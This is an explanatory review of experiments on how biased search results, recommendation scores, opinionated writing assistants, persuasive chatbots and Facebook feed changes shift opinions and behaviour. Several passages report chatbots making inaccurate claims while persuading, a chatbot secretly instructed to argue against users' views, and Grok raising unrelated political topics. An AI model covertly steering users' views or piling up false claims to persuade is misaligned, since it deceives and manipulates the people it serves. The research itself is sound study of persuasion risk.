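In Epstein and Li's *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), 1,137 Americans searched for information about artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. The researchers accepted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. The number who chose the view favoured by their search results rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence (about 13 percentage points), 30.9% for fracking (about 15 points) and 17.8% for whether people are born gay (about 10 points). The researchers did not mask the bias, and between 29% and 50% of participants noticed it. They collected the data in March 2016 and did not test whether the changes lasted.

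Epstein attributes the effect to habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to trust the top result even when a question has no single correct answer. In one of his experiments, biased political results had less influence on participants who had first used a search engine that put the answers to simple questions in random positions.

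Other researchers have found evidence against an effect of order alone. In *This is not what we ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) showed people with mild views on debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of bias. Attitudes changed about equally whatever the ranking. Further analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the pages they had read. The paper's main result is better described as a failure to replicate Epstein and Li's effect, although they list the paper among full or partial replications. The two sets of findings are compatible if a ranking works mainly by determining what people read, because it should then have little effect on someone who reads the whole list.

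Search engines now often put a direct answer above the results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared biased results with and without an answer box. In the first experiment, the VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the box clicked on about a fifth fewer results, so they were less likely to find a different view.

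### Epstein's claims about Google

Epstein has made claims that go well beyond the results of these experiments. He told the Senate subcommittee in 2023 that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that without monitoring it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. In ProMarket he wrote that the company had probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. That figure is similar to one in the 2015 paper, which says that nearly 25% of national elections are won by less than 3%. A narrow margin means a biased ranking could have changed the result, but it is not evidence that the ranking was biased or that it favoured the winner.

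To support the claim about 2016, Epstein needs evidence that Google's real rankings favoured Clinton. *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019), a PolitiFact fact-check, describes how Epstein's team looked for it. They recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, recorded their election-related searches over 25 days and paid crowd workers to rate the results for bias. On average the results favoured Clinton. The team discarded Gmail users' searches, whose results seemed less biased, on the theory that Google might have identified these users and sent them neutral results. This increased the measured bias. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that Epstein's paper did not give enough information to check how he had estimated votes from bias. Google denied ever re-ranking results to manipulate political sentiment.

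Clinton dismissed the study because it was based on 21 undecided voters. Epstein replied, in posts collected as AIBRT's *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM August 20, 2019* (2019), that he had preserved 13,207 searches and the 98,044 web pages they linked to. This is a good answer because he used the recruits to record what Google showed, not to measure whether they changed their minds. He added that results from Bing and Yahoo did not have the same bias, and that biased results would move votes whether or not anyone at Google intended it.

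Epstein is right that intent makes no difference to the number of votes. But if his claim does not depend on intent, it needs a standard for a neutral ranking. If newspapers published more critical articles about Donald Trump than about Clinton, a ranking that reflected the available articles would have favoured her. A difference between Google and Bing does not show which was closer to neutral. Evidence for other elections is also disputed, since Stanford News reported that an audit of about 4 million search results for candidates in 2018 found no favouritism towards either party.

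Even if Google's results did favour Clinton, the laboratory figures would probably exaggerate how many votes the results changed. In the national US experiment, participants rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at 1.9 out of 10 on average. The VMP was 38.7% among those who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. In India, where average familiarity with each candidate was about 8, the VMP was 10.6%. American voters in 2016 had been hearing about Clinton and Trump for years, so the Indian figure is the better guide.

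In the experiment, the participants also voted minutes after reading pages from a single source, before a colleague or a televised debate could change their minds again. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect they found might be temporary.

Epstein replies that people would see biased results hundreds of times during a campaign. Two of his 2025 papers extend the research in this direction. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts, and *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* examines similar bias on several platforms. He also argues that a campaign cannot counter a search ranking the way it can counter an opponent's advertisement, because one company handles about 90% of searches in most countries. Repetition could make the effect larger than a single search suggests, but a campaign that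 cannot change the ranking can still reach the same voters through television, volunteers and other websites. The Indian experiment took place amid that kind of competition, although it measured opinions immediately after the search.

### False recommendation scores

Experiments on shopping and entertainment avoid some of these problems, because participants can make the decision during the experiment. Many online services predict how much a customer will like an item and show the prediction as a star rating. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the prediction changes the customer's own opinion. Participants saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched the programme and then rated it themselves. Those shown a falsely high prediction rated the programme higher than those shown a falsely low one.

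Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they saw first. The size of the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just repeating the number they had seen. In another experiment, the researchers added errors of different sizes to the predictions, and people's ratings shifted roughly in proportion to the error.

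In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same group asked participants how much they would pay for digital songs after showing them star ratings presented as personal recommendations. Randomly assigned ratings changed how much participants were willing to pay, even when they had to listen to a sample first and could judge the song for themselves.

Anchoring also makes such systems harder to check. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the software shows her a prediction of five and she gives it four. The software records an error of one star instead of two, then learns from her four stars as if they were her independent opinion. Its measured accuracy improves even though it has learned less about her taste.

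### Opinionated writing assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found that a writing assistant changed both the opinions people expressed in posts about social media and their answers in a later survey on the topic. The 1,506 participants each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language-model assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts.

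The change in the posts alone would be weak evidence of persuasion, because people may accept a suggested sentence to save time. The survey is better evidence because participants answered it after writing. But they answered it soon afterwards, and some may have wanted their answers to match their posts.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to subjects such as standardized testing and the death penalty. Across two experiments with more than 2,500 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants did not realize that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Similar arguments shown to some people as ordinary text had less effect than the assistant. Reading new arguments therefore cannot explain the whole shift, and taking part in writing them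 may add to it.

In these experiments, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the effect. The labels in the search experiments may have worked better because they pointed people to pages that favoured the other candidate, while a general warning about a writing assistant does not supply the missing arguments.

An AI writing assistant can change how people write even if it wasn't set up to promote an opinion. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures, such as food and festivals. The Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when they had the assistant's suggestions. The study did not measure whether their views changed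 too.

Random assignment shows that the rankings, scores and suggestions caused these changes. But the researchers chose how strong to make the bias. Epstein and Robertson put nearly all the pages favouring one candidate ahead of those favouring the other, and Jakesch and colleagues built assistants to argue for one side. Commercial products may be less one-sided, and people can ignore them or switch to something else. To estimate a real product's effect, researchers need to know how biased it is and how people respond to it in everyday use.

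## Experiments with chatbots that try to persuade

A chatbot can respond to a person's objections as she raises them, which a search page or a writing suggestion cannot do. Political scientists have mostly tested chatbots' influence in survey experiments. They pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, while a control group talks to a chatbot about something neutral. In 2026 one team instead gave people a chatbot for everyday use and had it add political arguments wherever they fit. This had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

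### Conversations about candidates

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots during three national election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two. The researchers instructed it to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

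The effects were larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by about 10 points. The largest shift was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, tested with about 500 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. As in the search experiments, familiarity may explain part of this pattern. Fewer people had settled views on psychedelics than on Trump, and people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade.

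These shifts do not necessarily change votes, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers Trump. About a third of the effect remained a month later, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which a press release about the study, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives as a reason for caution about real campaigns.

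Much of the chatbots' persuasiveness came from facts. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using them, it became far less persuasive. Supplying factual information was also one of the strongest predictors of success among the 27 rhetorical strategies the team examined in the conversations. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, even though all of them were told to be truthful.

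### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Rand was also a senior author of a larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Science published at the same time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Effects are given in points on that scale, relative to a control group.

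Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasiveness. Later training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. A feed ranks posts in a similar way, but by predicted clicks. The method increased the persuasive effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6 points. It also made a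 small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted to spread propaganda could therefore avoid the safeguards on commercial models by training its own.

Personalization had little effect. Many people worried about it after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was widely reported to have targeted voters with messages based on their personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. In a smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in Hackenburg's larger study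 conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

The instructions given to the chatbot made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. They then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Across the eight instructions, persuasiveness rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions in the study.

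Chatbots that made more claims often made more false ones. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

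This trade-off does not mean that falsehoods are more persuasive than facts. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information in one test, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because, as Rand suggests, a chatbot runs out of accurate ones. A campaign could therefore spread false information unintentionally by choosing the chatbot that changed the most minds.

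### Comparisons with advertisements and skilled people

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that two older Claude models were about as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements. More than half of the chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. It made no detectable difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

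Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Conversations with four of the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from the 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The chatbots also had more of people's attention, since an advertisement lasted at most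 a minute and a typical conversation included more than 600 words from the chatbot.

These experiments complicate the finding about information. The same instruction to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without the instruction, in which case it would mainly make them drop other approaches that work. Across 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion, but urging the person to take a concrete action was. These associations do not establish causes, because a chatbot may urge action in response to signs that the person already agrees.

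*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with the best human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three concerned ten British policy proposals. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

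| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |

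The debaters included four world champions. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their results improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

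The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to 1.6.

At the same length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, which suggests that its lead came from how much it could write, not from choosing or expressing arguments better. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. But the experiment changed length, speed and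 the number of claims together, so it cannot show that the claims alone caused the lead. The slower AI kept about 70% of its effect with a third of the claims, so each additional claim seems to add less than the one before.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making more claims could persuade people. Each claim could add a reason, a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people could take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The third would come closer to manipulation, because the person would be responding to quantity without weighing the reasons. There is some evidence for this concern, since people could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This would also be a problem for anyone who relies on talking with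 an AI system to judge whether its work is sound.

The AI's lead may be smaller outside typed conversation, because it can't deliver 300 words in a second when speaking. The platform also prevented people from pasting prepared text, and the partners were strangers, while a voter may give more weight to a friend's message.

### From opinions to actions

People can change their opinions in a survey without acting on them. In the fourth experiment with human persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

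In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments on eight real petitions, about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organization. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

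The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase their support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign it. Information still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did.

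Campaigns similarly distinguish between persuading opponents and getting supporters to vote, and a survey of attitudes would miss any effect on turnout. But none of these experiments measured turnout, and signing a petition takes less effort than going to a polling place.

Most of the effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues later followed up with participants from the debater and canvasser experiments. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more when they received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

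### Covert persuasion in everyday use

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to influence users without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building their own chatbot service. The service ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Volunteers who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences so the new one would be useful from the start.

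For four weeks, participants used an ordinary version. The researchers paid them for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their trust in the service rose slightly. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot that secretly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
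- 1,106 people, the control group, continued with the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also continued with the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The secret instruction was to mention basic income only when the conversation already touched on something related, such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The chatbot could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. It argued against basic income with people who supported it and in favour with people who opposed it. This lasted eight weeks, and the researchers paid people in all three groups $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. They chose basic income because politicians seldom discuss it, so many people's views are not settled, and because everyday questions about work and money provide openings for it.

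At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The researchers asked the questions again after a final conversation, in which the chatbot tried to persuade the third group and talked about autumn with everyone else.

| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
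| Change in support for $1,500 a month, towards the side argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. For the $1,500 proposal, the range was −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close vote. Weekly surveys did not show the effect growing over time.

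The chatbot had few chances to persuade people. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested questions about money to every group's version of the service. By the end of the study, basic income had come up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group had never encountered it.

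### Why the two designs give different answers

Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish, as political scientists do, between receiving a message and accepting it. A survey experiment measures acceptance, because every participant in the persuasion group receives the message. The covert experiment measured both steps together, because its intention-to-treat effect also includes people who never encountered the subject.

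But low exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, they moved by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51). That is twice the average for the group but only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

The rest of the difference must come from what people received and when. A passing remark in a conversation about rent is weaker than several minutes of argument. Many people in the covert group also heard the argument weeks before the survey, while the other group answered immediately after their conversation. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who heard an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This group was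 not random, but the figure suggests that some of the gap arose because the effect faded over time. Hearing the argument more often did not seem to increase the effect. People whose usual questions gave the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

Another test suggests that a gentle instruction to a chatbot can shift people's opinions when they discuss the subject it concerns. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. With some participants, the chatbot secretly favoured social media, which moved their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those who were given a balanced view. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.10 standard deviations.

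Campaigns that use chatbots openly also need to get people to talk to them. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They also found that traditional methods were much easier to expand. Their estimate used models no more persuasive than advertisements, so newer ones could be cheaper if people agree to talk to them, though many may dislike being asked. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 3,600 people in the United States and Britain. People rated contact as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom if it aimed to persuade rather than inform, and if it came from an AI rather than a person.

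A company that already has millions of users does not face this problem, but it risks losing them. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the control group, so the commercial penalty that Velez and colleagues predict is based on what people said they would do. Users would notice more easily if a chatbot raised the subject more often or argued harder, as they did when xAI's Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations in 2025.

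### Limits of the covert experiment

The experiment covered only basic income, and several features probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few people have firm views on the subject, and the researchers paid participants to keep talking and added prompts that led towards economics. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so a chatbot given the same instruction about either subject would have had far fewer chances to persuade.

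Other features of the experiments may have made persuasion harder. The participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train it to persuade. People may come to trust a chatbot more after using it for years than after a month. And a company with a political agenda could slant answers on many subjects towards one party, although outsiders would then have more chances to notice.

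Neither design covers a voter who asks a chatbot how to vote. She brings up the subject herself and wants a full answer, so the chatbot can make many claims without seeming out of place. Her conversation resembles the survey experiments in these respects, but an ordinary chatbot hasn't been told to take a side, and it might mislead her by mistake. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of conversations in late September 2026, in which about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, asked for a voting recommendation.

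Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be hard to influence, because they tend to be politically engaged and have firm views. Someone who asks about an obscure ballot measure because she has no opinion on it is probably easier to influence. A company could slant only its chatbot's answers to such questions. Outsiders could look for this by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

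## Feed experiments run with Meta

A company that runs a platform can change what millions of users see and compare them with users who see no change. Meta, then called Facebook, worked with academics to run such experiments on election day in 2010 and 2012, and for several months around the 2020 presidential election. A single message raised turnout slightly in the early experiments, while large changes to the feed in 2020 had almost no measurable effect on political attitudes.

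### A message on election day

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on every American adult who opened Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, 2 November. The researchers randomly divided these users into three groups. About 60 million people saw a "social message" at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, linked to information about polling places and offered an "I Voted" button. The message also showed how many users had clicked the button and up to six photos of friends who had. Another 611,044 people saw the same message without the photos, and 613,096 saw no message.

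People can click a button without voting, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the social message than among those who saw nothing (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.72). The message without photos had no detectable effect.

The researchers also tested whether the message spread by comparing friends of people who saw the social message with friends of people who saw no message. Because the messages were assigned at random, the tendency of friends to resemble each other could not explain a difference between the two groups. The message affected only close friends, defined as the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook. The average user had about ten close friends. For each close friend who saw the social message, a person became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote.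 To estimate what chance alone would produce, the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the messages across the same network, and 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174 percentage points.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message increased turnout by about 60,000 people directly and another 280,000 through their friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population. They calculated the direct figure by taking 0.39% of the 6.3 million matched users, about 25,000 people, and scaling up because the records covered only about 40% of registered voters. The figure for friends is less certain. The effect per friend was barely statistically significant, and multiplying it by the number of close friends also multiplies any error. The effect is also surprisingly large, since it implies that having a close friend see the message raised a person's turnout more than half as much as seeing it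 themselves.

In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. This time they varied the banner at the top of the page separately from the feed stories about friends who had voted. They assigned 96% of users to both and 1% to neither. Among the 15 million users they matched to voting records, turnout was 74.08% with both and 73.91% with neither, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 gave a more precise estimate of 0.24 percentage points, with a range of 0.03 to 0.44.

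A smaller effect in 2012 than in 2010 would not be surprising, because people hear many other reminders to vote in a presidential year. The 2012 estimate also includes people who never logged in that day. Jones and colleagues estimated that 90,000 more people voted as a direct result, and 180,000 through close friends. The banner's effect seemed to spread to friends, but the effect of the stories in the feed did not.

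These experiments are good evidence that a platform can affect turnout, although the numbers are uncertain. They tested an added message, not the ranking of posts, and Facebook showed the message to supporters of every party.

### Three changes to the feed in 2020

For the 2020 election, 17 academics worked with Meta researchers on a much larger project, the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Three of its experiments changed what people saw in their feeds from late September to late December. Meta invited people to take part through a message at the top of their feeds, and about 1.3% of those who saw it on Facebook agreed. The researchers surveyed participants before and after the election and compared each altered feed with the standard one.

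In the first experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave a random group of users a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Iyer also writes that time on the platforms fell by 73%, but this is a mistake, because 73% is how much more time the control group spent on Facebook than the average monthly user.

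After three months, the chronological feed had not significantly changed affective polarization, disagreement on issues or political knowledge. Turnout did not detectably change either.

The second experiment removed reshares, which are posts that users pass on from someone else. According to a news release from Princeton's school of public affairs, Princeton SPIA (2023), a random subset of a sample of 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshares for three months. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. Their daily time on Facebook fell by about 5%. Their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change, but they knew less about recent news, evidently because reshares had carried useful information as well as unreliable stories.

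The third experiment dealt with "echo chambers", in which people hear mostly from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of the users assigned to the experiment, the software lowered the ranking of all posts, including family photos, from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning. The table shows how each change altered the average Facebook feed. The remaining posts came from sources that leaned clearly to neither side.

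| Feed | From like-minded sources | From sources on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources ranked lower | 36.2% | 27.9% |

In the third experiment, the treatment group saw about 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for the control group. They also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But they were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

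Nyhan and colleagues measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed significantly, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth estimate was an increase of 0.056 standard deviations in how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology. Critics of echo chambers would expect a decrease, but this estimate was less precise than the others.

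The effects were probably small partly because politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook. For the typical user, about 7% of posts were about politics and about 7% were news. Participants also heard about the election from television, friends and other websites. And the experiment reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, because the researchers did not want to risk making people more polarized.

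Another paper from the project used data on 208 million American adults, without changing their feeds, to compare the political news they could have seen from their friends, pages and groups with what they saw and what they reacted to. As Iyer summarizes it, liberal and conservative audiences became more separate at each step. This is evidence that ranking and people's own choices together sort audiences, but not that the sorting changes what people think.

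### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Changing a feed's ranking might not remove all of the feed's effects on people. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) therefore paid people to leave the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on that platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the election, and offered the others $25 to deactivate for only the first week. The groups therefore differed for the remaining five weeks.

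Most people complied. In those five weeks, the six-week group was about 83% less likely than the control group to use the platform on a given day. The researchers scaled up their estimates to show the effect of staying off completely. People who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, or roughly a quarter of the time the control group spent on Facebook. The experiment therefore compared Facebook with a mixture of other activities, including other feeds.

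The clearest effect was on political participation, which fell by 0.167 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.090 without Instagram. Most of the fall was in online activities such as posting about politics and signing petitions. People who left Facebook also scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on knowledge of recent news. They may have become better at telling true stories from misinformation, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

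Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Issue polarization, beliefs about the fairness of the election, and turnout did not detectably change. The margin of error for turnout was about 1.6 percentage points in each direction.

The estimate for votes is harder to interpret. Allcott and colleagues counted a reported vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, with a range of −0.046 to −0.005. That is equivalent to 13 of every 1,000 participants switching from Trump to Biden, or a drop of about 1.2 percentage points in Trump's share of the two-candidate vote among participants. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect.

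The Facebook result for Trump votes missed the threshold for significance that the researchers had set in advance. They tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. With 16 independent tests and no real effects, there would be a better than even chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold. They had therefore committed to an adjusted measure, the Q-value, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results they call significant. The Q-value for Trump votes was 0.076, above their threshold of 0.05. Without the adjustment, the result would have counted as significant, because a difference this large would arise by chance only 1.5% of the time.

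Some evidence suggests the effect is real. About 20% of the control group voted differently from how they had said they would, so votes could still change. Several other measures also shifted away from Trump and the Republicans when people left Facebook, though none of these shifts was statistically significant. But opinions of Trump hardly changed. Based on the usual link between opinions and votes, the researchers calculated that the small change in opinion would lower the vote measure by about 0.008, less than a third of their estimate. If Facebook did help Trump among these users, the true effect was probably smaller than 0.026.

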